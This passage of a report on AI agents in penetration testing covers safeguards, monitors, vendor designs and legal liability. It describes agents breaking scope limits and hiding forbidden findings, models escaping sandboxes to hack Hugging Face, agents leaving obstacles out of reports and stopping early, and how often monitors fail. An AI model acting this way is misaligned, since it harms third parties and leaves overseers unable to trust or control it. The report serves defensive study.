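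Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were too small for statistical tests. Nine of that version's eleven findings were valid, so its true rate of valid findings could be from about 48% to 98%. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

Older comparisons are useful mainly as history. On AutoPenBench, a 2024 benchmark of 33 practice attacks, a fully autonomous agent completed 21% of the attacks and one working with a person completed 64%. AISI's late 2026 results, in which models took over a hardened network unaided, show how quickly such a gap can close.

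*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared testers working with and without an AI. The researchers paired 40 people by experience and gave one person in each pair Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to test an identical copy of a simulated network. The researchers counted a finding only if the record of the test supported it. Participants with the AI produced more valid findings and reached more machines, but they also tested systems outside the scope more often. A participant without the AI got the highest individual score.

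The researchers also ran the same AI on its own, and it failed to break into any machine on the internal network. This was a single run with one model, and AISI's results suggest that some agents can get that far without a person's help.

The trial's findings about accuracy may hold true for longer. Participants' exchanges with the AI helped verify and correct results, but the AI's reports could still be inaccurate or incomplete. Testers who used the same AI also tended to follow similar paths through the network unless they redirected it. A client who hires two testing firms to get a wider view may get less variety than expected if both use the same model.

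Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, and 85% thought human involvement would still be necessary even if AI could technically do the whole job. Many of them earn their living from that involvement, so the survey is better evidence of what the profession expects than of whether accurate findings require human involvement.

### The work that findings create

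Someone has to check the flaws an agent reports and fix them, and there are signs that this now takes longer than finding them. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source code itself and publishes a ledger of the results. By October the company had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). It describes human validation as its bottleneck. At about 1,000 reviews a month, the remaining 23,000 would take nearly two years, even if the models found nothing more.

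The Glasswing ledger listed 37,966 findings by 2 November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. Two months earlier, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had counted 202 fixed and 2,096 reported. Between the two counts, the number waiting with maintainers more than doubled, while 15 more were marked as fixed.

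VulnCheck calls this a staggering failure, though it has a commercial interest in the subject. The ledger probably undercounts repairs. Anthropic updates it in occasional batches, and VulnCheck found 442 entries in the CVE catalogue that credit Anthropic, about twice the 217 marked as fixed in the ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and patch without announcing them. The 217 is therefore best read as a minimum. Still, unless the undercount is very large, reports are arriving faster than fixes.

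Delay may also give criminals time to find flaws before they are fixed, a risk that the number of fixes doesn't measure. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Some of the increase may be overdue bookkeeping, but VulnCheck attributes it to the long wait, during which other people find and fix the same flaws. If other researchers can find them, criminals with similar models probably can too.

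OSS Scanner addresses Anthropic's shortage of reviewers by sending findings to projects sooner and leaving the first check to maintainers, many of whom have less money and fewer staff than Anthropic. Curl's team had to assess 45 reports to find five vulnerabilities, or nine reports per vulnerability, compared with more than 20 during the worst of 2025. The other 36 genuine bugs also needed work, and 11 of the reported problems were still waiting when Stenberg wrote. The project may leave the service if the findings remain so trivial.

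In *The pressure*, Stenberg described spending almost every day on security reports and worried about the health of the team. The curl project would like the companies that build it into their products to pay for more developers, but Stenberg didn't expect much to change.

Maintainers can't safely ignore the queue of reports, because one of them may describe a serious flaw. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg explained that the project was bringing its October release forward because of one report of a significant flaw. The release also fixed 21 less serious ones.

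A company that tests its own software has more control than curl does, because it decides how often the agent runs and can assign developers to the repairs. It should match how often the agent runs to how many developers it assigns. If its developers can fix ten flaws a week and the agent reports 50, the backlog grows by 40 a week, and the company must keep this written list of its own weaknesses secret. Calibrated decision models of the kind dos Santos proposes might help rank the flaws, but they wouldn't speed up the repairs.

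### When a clean report hides a gap

If an agent reports a false flaw, someone will probably notice when they try to fix it. But if it skips part of the system and doesn't mention this, the client receives a shorter report and may think the system has fewer flaws than it does.

When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller companion model in November 2026, it warned that in two of its tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to Codex, the company's programming agent, reduced these omissions substantially. The tests weren't penetration tests, so they don't show how often the problem would occur in one. But testing firms have good reason to want GPT-6.2 Astra after its success in AISI's test.

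When an AI agent finds no flaws, a client's estimate of its risk can fall sharply. Suppose a bicycle shop thinks there is a 50% chance that its website has a serious flaw, and it hires an agent that would find such a flaw 90% of the time if it tested the whole site. If the agent tests the whole site and finds nothing, the chance of a serious flaw falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%.

Now suppose that the agent's test account stopped working early on, so it never saw the pages behind the login, where 40% of serious flaws would be. Its chance of finding a flaw was then 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. After a clean report, the chance that the site has a flaw is 0.23/(0.23 + 0.5), or about 32%. If the report doesn't mention the failed account, the shop will still believe that the chance is 9%. One sentence about the account would have let the shop fix it and run the test again.

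An agent can leave gaps in its testing even when nothing blocks it. In the university study, OpenAI's Codex, an existing agent, reported after less than 20 minutes that it was finished, while the professionals worked for up to ten hours. A report that contains findings can also be misleading. ARTEMIS's notes on the remote-access page might have convinced a reader that the agent had examined the page thoroughly, but it had missed the flaw that would let an attacker take control of the whole machine.

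A client shouldn't rely only on the agent's summary of what it tested, because an agent that forgot an obstacle will leave it out. The shop's developers can list every page and function of the website and compare the list with a separate program's record of the agent's requests. This would immediately show that the agent missed the pages behind the login, but not whether it tested the other pages well.

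To measure that, the shop could plant flaws in the staging copy, as DARPA did. If the agent finds none of the three planted behind the login, something has gone wrong in its testing of that area. Finding every planted flaw is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent with a recall of only 74% would still have about a one in twenty chance of finding ten out of ten, and the result applies only to flaws like those the developers thought to plant.

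## Safeguards that work without step-by-step approval

A person who approves an agent's actions checks whether each one is in scope and whether it would do harm. Separate software can do much of the scope check by comparing addresses with the client's list of permitted targets, but judging harm is harder to automate.

### Instructions and external controls

To keep an agent on the bicycle shop's staging copy, a tester can tell it to stay there or connect it to a network that reaches nothing else. *A safety framework for autonomous offensive security agents*, published by the testing company Sprocket Security in August 2026, calls the instruction a "behavioral" control and the network limit a "structural" one. An agent may stop following an instruction after a prompt injection, late in a long test, or when the vendor changes the model. A structural control is meant to hold whatever the model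 does. Sprocket Security recommends structural controls for irreversible actions and wherever a wrong permission would do serious harm, and instructions for limits too vague to write as code.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the security company Dreadnode, tested whether agents obey scope limits in 30 practice tasks where they could reach the goal only by breaking those limits. Eight models broke the limits in 13% to 66% of runs. An AI grader identified many of these violations but sometimes raised false alarms, and correcting for the false alarms lowers the range to about 4–62%. Stating the limits in the formal style of a bug bounty programme worked no better overall than stating them in a casual message. Agents would probably break the limits less often in tasks where they could succeed within them.

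Having a person at the keyboard doesn't prevent out-of-scope testing. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 participants with an AI tested something outside the scope, compared with 2 of the 20 without one. The group with an AI made 505 out-of-scope attempts and the other group made 8, although four people accounted for 87% of the 505. One participant picked an out-of-scope option that the AI had proposed. The AI later recognised that it was out of scope but carried on because the participant had approved it. A network limit would have blocked the attempt despite the approval, and Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing scope that way.

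### The main safeguards

The table lists safeguards in roughly the order they apply during a test. The last column gives the domain of the OWASP standard, *APTS*, that requires each safeguard and the lowest tier at which the requirement applies.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it can't prevent | OWASP domain and tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the client owns the target | Tests ordered against someone else's system | An agent leaving the target later | None by name |
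| Scope check before every action | Contact with systems off the list | Damage to systems on it | Scope enforcement, Tier 1 |
| List of permitted actions, held outside the model | Kinds of action nobody agreed to | Harmful use of a permitted action | Safety controls, Tier 1 |
| Classification by impact | Risky actions running as routine | Harm from an action in the wrong class | Safety controls, Tier 1 |
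| Rate limits | Overloaded servers | Harm from a single request | Safety controls, Tier 1 |
| Isolation of the machine that runs the tools | Damage to the tester's own systems and other clients | Damage to the target, which the machine has to reach | Safety controls, Tier 2 |
| Live monitoring | A long series of bad actions | The first bad action, unless the monitor can block it | Human oversight, Tier 1 |
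| Automatic halt and kill switch | Further harm | Harm already done | Safety controls and human oversight, Tier 1 |
| Logs the agent can't alter | Hidden or disputed actions | The actions themselves | Auditability, Tier 2 |
| Checks and clean-up afterwards | Leftover accounts and files | Loss of data that has already leaked | Safety controls, Tier 1 for checks and Tier 2 for clean-up |

### Ownership and scope

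Shah argues in *AI Pentesting*, a list of minimum requirements from the vendor Aikido, that a platform should itself verify ownership of the target before a test, because otherwise anyone could use the platform as a general attack tool. For example, the vendor could ask the bicycle shop to publish a code on its website. This proves that someone can edit the site, but that person may lack the authority to permit an attack on it. Repeating the check whenever the agent finds a new address would also prevent the mix-up between the two Larkfields, since nobody at the shop could publish a code on the foreign firm's site. None of OWASP's requirements has ownership in its title, and the nearest one covers validating the rules of engagement.

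Shah expects agents to drift out of scope eventually, for example by following a link from a staging copy to production. A scope check on the network blocks such a request before it leaves the tester's system.

XBOW's *Engineering the Impossible* describes a commercial version. All of an agent's traffic passes through a separate program that blocks connections to anything outside the agreed limits, and the agent can't widen those limits during a test. XBOW argues that under this design Claude Mythos 5 could never have published malicious software in a public library, because the program would have blocked the library's address. That follows if the program works and the library is outside the agreed limits. However, agents often need to download tools, which is why AISI gave its agents internet access. A tester whose agent needs the library would have to allow downloads from it but block uploads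 to it.

### Permitted actions and their impact

When a permitted and a forbidden action go to the same server, software has to recognise the kind of request as well as its destination to tell them apart. In one ScopeBench task, for example, the agent may read a helpdesk's support tickets but may not change who owns them.

A list of permitted actions can restrict an AI tool without step-by-step approval if its entries are narrow. "Read a ticket" is a useful entry, but "run a command" permits almost anything. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026), an academic survey, recommends checking actions after the model requests them and before its tools run them. It claims only that such checks make unsafe actions less likely.

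An agent can also do a lot of harm while staying in scope. In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a Stanford student project, Ho gave four models half an hour on each of two simulated targets and told them that every service was in scope. On a business website, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini kept the site running but exposed personal records 21,619 times, counting repeats. At a water-treatment plant, Claude Haiku found 8 of the 10 known flaws, but the plant failed 83% of its automatic checks during the run. The other three models left the plant working and found at most two flaws.

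Each model tested each target only once, so these results don't show which model is safer. But a scope check would have allowed everything the models did. A rate limit might have reduced the number of records exposed, but it wouldn't stop a single command that puts the plant into an unsafe state. To block such a command, the software needs rules for which commands are dangerous at a water plant, and someone who understands the plant has to write them.

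Sprocket Security's approach is to limit how far an agent goes to prove a flaw. If reading one row of a database table shows that the agent could read the whole table, it should stop there. A cap on data retrieval could enforce part of this rule, but someone still has to decide how much proof is enough for each kind of flaw.

### Isolation

An agent's tools should run on a machine that holds nothing the tester needs to keep. Shah reports that agents sometimes run a command on their own machine when they appear to have run it on the target. Isolation limits the damage from such a mistake and keeps one client's data away from an agent working for another.

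OWASP requires this kind of isolation only from Tier 2, so a client can't assume that a Tier 1 platform has it. Isolation can also fail, as it did when the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face escaped through a previously unknown flaw.

### Rapid7's design

Rapid7's *Formalizing Red Teaming Offensive Methodology as a Multi-Agent AI Architecture* (2026) describes a system that combines several of these safeguards. Rapid7 sells security services, and its internal testing team built the system. A coordinating agent decides what the test needs next but runs no tests itself. It gives the work to specialist agents, which explore the target, read code, run tests or write reports.

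When a specialist agent proposes a test on a running system, the software first checks whether the target is within the authorised scope. If it isn't, the software reports the discovery and leaves the target alone. Otherwise, it classifies the test as non-destructive, destructive or ambiguous. The basic rule requires a person's approval for destructive and ambiguous tests, but for now Rapid7 has a tester approve every test on a running system.

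This is how the design would handle four proposals at the bicycle shop:

| Proposed test | In scope? | Class | Current version | Version Rapid7 is working towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter a harmless value in the staging site's search box | Yes | Non-destructive | A tester decides | Runs without approval |
| Delete an invented order | Yes | Destructive | A tester decides | A tester decides |
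| Run a program with unclear effects | Yes | Ambiguous | A tester decides | A tester decides |
| Probe the voucher supplier's server | No | None | Reported, never run | Reported, never run |

The classification would matter much more in the planned version, because testers would no longer review a harmful test labeled "non-destructive". Rapid7 can measure that risk before the change by counting how often testers reject tests that the current version labels non-destructive, provided the testers read each one carefully.

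To save money, Rapid7 also replaced some of its agents' routine work, such as looking up web addresses, with fixed scripts. Because each script does only one job, the agents have fewer chances to do something unexpected. Rapid7 thinks agents can have more autonomy in an internal lab than in a test for a client. It reports exceptional results from the system but publishes no error rates. Testers still approve every live test, so Rapid7's experience isn't evidence that the other safeguards could replace that approval.

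### Monitoring and stopping a run

The simplest monitors follow fixed rules. XBOW pauses a test if the target stops responding, the agent's login fails or the site starts blocking its requests. The agent doesn't decide whether to continue. Ho's software checked the water plant every 20 seconds, so a similar rule could have stopped Claude Haiku soon after the first failure, though that wouldn't have repaired the plant. Sprocket Security treats limits on time and spending as a last resort, because they end a run even when every other control has failed.

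Fixed rules can't recognise every harmful action, so some platforms have a second language model check each action before it runs. XBOW's version, the Guardian, receives the proposed action but not the agent's reasons for it. XBOW claims that the agent can't persuade or bypass the Guardian, but it doesn't publish how often the Guardian is wrong.

In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) measured how often such checks fail. They asked five professional penetration testers to label 4,897 agent actions as in or out of scope, and compared the testers' majority verdicts with those of eight models. The model that missed the fewest violations caught 94% of them, but 61% of its warnings were false. The tasks were designed to tempt agents out of scope, and 7.7% of the actions were violations. Violations would be rarer in an ordinary test, so a larger share of the warnings would be false.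 If 4 of an agent's 400 actions were out of scope, a model with the same error rates would probably catch all four but also raise about 50 false alarms.

A second model gives more protection if the platform ends the run after the first warning. Suppose an agent tries ten times to leave its scope, and the second model has an independent 94% chance of catching each attempt. If the agent may continue after a blocked attempt, there is a 46% chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.94¹⁰). If the platform ends the run the first time the second model catches an attempt, the chance falls to 6%, because an attempt can succeed only if the model misses the first one.

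However, ending the run at every warning is impractical, because false alarms would stop it after about eight harmless actions on average. Asking a person to check each warning brings back approval fatigue. Similarly, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use too long. A network rule is a better trigger for an automatic stop, because it seldom mistakes a listed address for an unlisted one.

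### Logs and clean-up

A test's result doesn't show everything the agent did to get it. Caldwell and colleagues found 558 ScopeBench runs in which an agent broke its limits. In 331 of them (59%), the agent never submitted the text it was looking for, so checking only the answers would have missed the violations. In 46 of those 331, the agent had found the text through a forbidden action and then left it out of its answer.

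The log should therefore come from software that the agent can't control. OWASP requires a tamper-evident log at Tier 1 and a log kept separate from the agent's environment at Tier 2. A complete log can still be hard to use. Yu and colleagues kept 2,250 files from 20 participants' work with the AI, and the evidence for a single finding was often spread over several files. They recommend that tools link each finding to the actions and evidence behind it.

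After the test, the log can serve as a list of what to clean up. OWASP's Tier 1 requires a check that the client's systems are still intact, and Tier 2 adds automated clean-up. Software can delete a test account or restore a setting if the log records what the agent changed, but it can't take back a customer's details once they have been sent to an outside company. The platform therefore has to control where data goes during the test.

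Sprocket Security argues that *APTS* doesn't provide for rules about other people's data that an agent finds by accident. OWASP has a Tier 1 requirement on discovering and handling sensitive data, so the gap may be narrower than Sprocket Security suggests. A client can avoid the question by stating in the contract what data the tester may keep and for how long.

### What changed after the 2026 incidents

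Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of records afterwards. Before restarting its cyber tests, it added a monitor for attempts to escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. When the monitor detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

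Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules:

- **Internet access.** The test environment has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation. The only outside connection is to the model itself.
- **A trial of the sandbox.** Before the real test, the model looks for weaknesses in its sandbox under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it gets out.
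- **A task with a solution.** The tester confirms that the model can complete the task, so that it has less reason to look elsewhere.
- **Explicit scope.** The prompt lists the targets and permitted actions, and states limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which becomes false if someone misconfigures the network.
- **Monitoring during the run.** The monitor knows the scope, and it ends the exercise and alerts a person if the model leaves it.

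AISI is making similar changes. It now requires a justification for internet access, which it previously allowed in these tests, and is adding finer controls on what agents can reach. It is also introducing checks that the agent can complete each task by the intended route, and monitoring that can block an action during a run. AISI's general principle is that containment should hold even if the model tests it.

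Most of these changes would also suit a client's test, although the tester can't promise that there is a flaw to find. Instead, the tester can check that the target is online and the agent's account works, and tell the agent that finding nothing is an acceptable result. A test of a live website also needs a network connection, so the tester has to restrict that connection to the client's systems.

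Anthropic's rules don't cover customers who use its models with the normal safeguards. At the end of August, the company was still preparing similar practices for partners that use Mythos 5 without those safeguards. Neither organisation has published a before-and-after comparison, so it is too early to tell how much the changes have reduced the risk.

### Test results and vendors' claims

*AIRGuard* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents in general, provides the most direct comparison of an instruction with an external control. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time without the researchers' rules, 17% with the rules in the agent's prompt, and 4% when separate software enforced them. However, software enforcement also reduced the share of legitimate work the agent completed from 86% to 75%. In a penetration test, a similar drop could mean missed flaws.

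However, a control outside the agent isn't necessarily better than an instruction. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), an agent broke its organisation's policy in more than 98% of risky situations when it hadn't seen the policy, and in 13–15% when the policy was in its prompt. When three other models with no special training checked the actions instead, they let through 10–17% of violations, about the same as the instruction. A model that the researchers had trained to do the checking let through about 8%. These checkers could only accept or reject an action, while the agent with the policy in its prompt could choose a different one.

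External controls also depend on the rules people give them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote four rules for an agent before it began a simulated day's work, and others approved its actions one at a time. In an analysis of 94 participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than step-by-step approval did. Only 16 of the 94 had written rules, so the true gap could be from 10 to 40 points. Approval wasn't reliable either, since people who used it accepted 40% of the overreaching actions they saw. Penetration testers should be able to write better rules than these participants did, but the result suggests that written limits aren't always better than human approval.

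The evidence for vendors' complete systems is much weaker. XBOW, Aikido, Rapid7 and Sprocket Security explain why their safeguards should work, but the documents discussed here don't report how often those safeguards fail. Sprocket Security acknowledges that nobody has yet independently validated its framework across several vendors.

The case for network limits therefore rests mainly on how they work and on what happened without them. Anthropic's review of its recent internal tests adds some support. In the tests that used its sandbox tools, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach off-limits outside systems. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a break-in outside the sandbox. These mistakes suggest that testers should worry at least as much about setting up a limit wrongly as about the agent breaking through it.

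A client can check for such mistakes without knowing how the platform works. Sprocket Security recommends testing scope controls against known out-of-scope targets before the agent starts. The bicycle shop could set up an empty server of its own, leave it off the list and ask the vendor to show that the platform can't connect to it. Below Tier 2, OWASP doesn't require vendors to retest their safety controls after updates, so the shop should repeat the check after each one.

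That check covers one limit, but a client also needs to know how well the whole platform behaves when its agent is stuck. Caldwell and colleagues designed ScopeBench partly to test this. A vendor could run the same model with and without the platform's safeguards, then publish how many violations the safeguards prevented and how much legitimate work they blocked.

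## Who may authorise an autonomous test and who answers for damage

A scope check can keep an agent to the addresses a client lists, but the client must have the right to list them. Only someone who controls a system can consent to an attack on it, and without that consent the attack is usually a crime. Even if the owner wants the test, the company that supplies the language model may not let it carry out attacks, and an auditor or regulator may not accept the results.

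### What counts as unauthorised access

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), whose official text is on govinfo. A person commits an offence by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" and obtaining information from it. The Act doesn't define that phrase, but it does define "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access to obtain or alter information one isn't entitled to. A tester who logs in to the bicycle shop with an ordinary customer's account and reads another customer's orders would probably fit this definition, unless the shop had agreed to the attempt.

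Under section 17 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person's access is unauthorised if they aren't entitled to control it and have no consent from anyone who is. A shop therefore can't authorise an attack on its voucher supplier's server, even if the two systems are connected.

Both laws also depend on the person's state of mind:

| | US Act | UK Act |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The person intentionally accesses the computer | The person intends to get access and knows that it is unauthorised |
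| Reckless damage | The person intentionally accesses the computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage | The person knows that the act is unauthorised and is reckless about whether it will impair a computer |
| Longest sentence for reckless damage, first offence | 5 years, if it causes a listed harm such as losses of $5,000 | 10 years, or more if it risks serious damage to a country or to people's welfare |

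A tester may have to comply with both UK and US law. The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* can apply if either the accused or the target computer is in the UK, and the US *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* can cover computers abroad that affect American commerce.

### When an agent leaves its scope by itself

Suppose a tester tells an agent to stay on a shop's staging copy, but it breaks into a foreign company, Larkfield Cycles, instead. The tester didn't want this or know about it.

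The tester seems not to have committed the UK access offence, which requires knowing that the access is unauthorised. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), reaches a similar view of OpenAI's conduct and sees a possible gap in the law for companies that negligently or recklessly release a dangerous system. The UK offences of reckless damage don't fill this gap, because they also require the person to know that the act is unauthorised. They do cover "causing an act to be done", so a tester who knowingly sends an agent into someone else's system can't avoid liability on the grounds that software carried out the act.

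*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests that a company could be reckless if it switches off a capable model's safeguards and leaves it a connection to outside networks. But in the US Act "recklessly" applies to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. The paper cites the 1991 appeal of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across a network and caused damage without further direction. The precedent is weaker than it first appears, because Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, whereas the tester wanted the agent to stay out of them.

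Former prosecutors disagree about how far the Act reaches. Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, who once led a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, as saying he wouldn't look to charge the 2026 hacks under the current Act. Michael Zweiback, who led a similar unit in Los Angeles, thinks the department has laws it could use against a company that tests agents recklessly. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in private practice, argues that only the first company could say it didn't know what its agents might do. A company that knows agents sometimes leave their scope may still not know that its own agent has done so, but that ignorance is harder to excuse.

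Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) considers a case almost identical to Larkfield, in which a security agent leaves its authorised environment, and concludes that criminal intent would be hard to prove. Ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or excessive permissions could make it easier to prove. US courts also recognise wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding facts that would confirm a crime, so a tester can't safely switch off monitoring to stay ignorant. A tester who lets the agent continue after a monitor reports that it is inside the wrong company largely loses the defence of ignorance.

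### The company or the user

In August 2026, a US appeals court considered who "accesses" a website when an agent does the browsing. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose shopping assistant used Amazon on customers' behalf. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court thought that the customer, not Perplexity, probably accessed Amazon. The law firm Shumaker quotes the court as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person".

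The decision depended on how the assistant worked. It ran on the customer's computer and sent screenshots to Perplexity, which returned instructions but never contacted Amazon's servers. The court left open whether the answer would differ for agents with more autonomy, or for companies whose own servers connect to the target. A testing platform that attacks from the vendor's machines falls into the second group, so its vendor shouldn't expect the decision to protect it. A consultant who runs an agent on a laptop looks more like the customer, and may be the one who "accessed" the target. The court was reviewing only a temporary order, and the assistant had done what Amazon's customers asked. The court didn't decide who answers for an agent that does something nobody asked for.

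### Who pays the victim

The US Act also lets a victim sue for compensation if its losses reach $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating the break-in. If the foreign Larkfield paid a specialist $200 an hour for 30 hours, the $6,000 bill would pass the threshold even if the agent had damaged nothing. Larkfield would still have to prove a violation, including intent, and the Act excludes claims for negligent software design.

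Negligence under ordinary civil law is therefore the more likely route to liability. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains that the victim would have to show that the company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Each publicised incident makes the next one easier to foresee. A testing firm that left an agent's network open in 2024 might have said the result was a surprise, but that defence would be much less convincing after the 2026 disclosures.

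The law still treats an AI agent differently from an employee. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, points out that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face. In California, Alston & Bird reports, a company that developed, modified or used an AI generally can't avoid civil liability solely because the AI acted autonomously. Companies that "used" the AI could include the testing firm and its client.

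### Investigations and reforms since the incidents

By late September, the FBI had not announced an investigation into the hacks. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that FBI director Kash Patel suggested concentrating on people who create models in order to commit crimes. A June executive order directs prosecutors to prioritise cases where someone uses AI to break into computers, but it doesn't change what they have to prove.

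Fifteen states asked OpenAI to preserve its records and stop the tests behind the hacking until it could show that it could run them responsibly (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Alabama's attorney general followed with a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026), and California sued in November (Johnson, 2026). California alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company obstructed the state's investigation. No court has ruled on these allegations, but they closely follow the reasoning of a negligence claim.

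Hugging Face demanded $100 million from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, but Hugging Face's chief executive has said the company won't take legal action. Without a lawsuit from the best-known victim, a court may take longer to decide how such losses should be shared.

In October the UK government announced that it would look at how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The National Cyber Security Centre and AISI are also working on how to respond to incidents involving agents. Martin's *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (2026) reports a plan to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for breaches.

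Ministers have also promised a legal defence for security researchers. *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, published by The Record, cites people briefed on the plan who said the defence would cover only scanning, done personally by British nationals with an accreditation that about 300 people hold. The plan doesn't address whether an agent's work would count. A penetration test with the owner's consent doesn't need this defence, but a researcher who sends an agent to examine strangers' systems would need it. In the US, Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found no protection for AI-assisted security research in any of the ten bills it examined.

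### What the contract should add

The usual rules of engagement rely on testers to stop and ask when they reach something unexpected. XBOW's *Legal Boundaries of AI Penetration Testing* recommends spelling out when an agent must do so, with a mandatory review before it gains extra privileges, moves to another machine, opens sensitive data or interacts with production systems. The company warns elsewhere that a human in the loop can become a liability, yet this advice is close to what supporters of human approval want.

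For the bicycle shop, the extra clauses might look like this:

| Subject | Wording that is too loose for an agent | Wording the shop could use |
|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | "Automated tools are permitted" | The agent may attack the staging copy without approval. On the live website it may only read public pages until a named employee approves more |
| Other companies | "Connected systems are in scope" | The agent must not contact the payment company, the courier or the voucher supplier, and must report any route to them |
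| Customers' data | "Handle personal data with care" | The agent stops after one record. The tester masks the name and deletes the record within 30 days, and nobody trains a model on it |
| Passwords | "Testers may use passwords they find" | The agent may try them on the staging copy only |
| Repairs | "The vendor will check fixes" | The vendor reruns the saved steps. A new route into the system needs new permission |

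Cloud services need particular care, because the shop may own its website but not the machines it runs on. XBOW advises clients to identify the companies that own those machines and confirm permission before the test. It also argues that a clause offers limited protection if the product can't enforce it, so the shop should ask which software control corresponds to each row. XBOW sells such controls, but the advice is sound for any supplier's product.

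The contract should also settle who pays if something goes wrong. In an indemnity, one party promises to cover certain losses the other suffers. The shop might ask the vendor to cover losses from out-of-scope attacks, data leaks and failed safety controls, while the vendor might ask the shop to cover losses from a wrong target list. The vendor's promise is worth only what the vendor or its insurer can pay. An indemnity also can't stop the foreign Larkfield from suing either party, or a prosecutor from bringing charges.

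Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document the risk assessment, the containment and who approved any reduction in safeguards. They think these records can be an effective defence against a claim of recklessness, but the records help only if the decision was reasonable. A memo showing that someone knew the network was open and started the agent anyway would mainly support the claim.

### Rules about who may test

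A company often orders a test because someone else requires it. PCI DSS 4.0.1, the payment-card industry's security standard, requires internal and external penetration tests at least once a year and after significant changes. The tester may be an employee or an outsider, but must be qualified and organisationally independent of the systems under test.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is stricter for the financial companies that regulators select. They must normally undergo a threat-led penetration test, which imitates real attackers, on live production systems at least every three years. The testers must have a good reputation and proven expertise, hold certification or follow a formal code of conduct, and carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

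An agent can't carry insurance or follow a professional code, so a person or firm has to meet these conditions. Neither set of rules mentions AI agents, so it is unclear how much of the work a qualified tester can hand to one and still count as the person who did it. A company should ask its auditor or regulator about this before the test, because even a technically excellent report is of little use for compliance if the auditor rejects it.

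### Whether an auditor can rely on the results

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)* (2026) is meant to help auditors decide whether a platform's test results can be relied on. OWASP's *APTS* covers whether the platform can operate safely. An agent could report its findings perfectly and still crash the network, so APAS forbids vendors to present its certification as proof of safety. All four of its named lead authors and contributors work for Terra Security, which sells AI penetration tests.

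APAS has three levels of reliance on test results. At R1, the results are only supplementary evidence. At R2, an auditor can use them directly to add to other testing. At R3, they can replace part of a required penetration test, but even then an auditor doesn't have to accept them.

A vendor has to state the level in a longer code that also describes the conditions. The standard's example is "APAS BB-T2C / X2-C2-Q4 / E3 [P-021] {R2}":

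| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| BB | The agent had no source code |
| T2C | The test was meant to produce evidence for compliance |
| X2-C2 | The agent led, and people actively worked with it |
| Q4 | An auditor can use the evidence without the vendor's interpretation |
| E3 and P-021 | The type of environment, and a profile of the access and tools available |
| R2 | The results can add to other testing, but not replace it |

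A result applies only to that combination. A vendor whose agent earns R2 with human help can't claim R2 for the same agent working alone. More autonomy doesn't in itself earn a better grade, so a less autonomous system can score higher.

APAS has strict rules for checking agents' reports, which can be hard to trust. A finding counts as confirmed only if an evaluator reproduces it without relying on the agent's account, or checks independently preserved evidence when repeating the attack would be unsafe. Agreement between two of the vendor's own models isn't enough. To check a repair, the tester must rerun the recorded steps.

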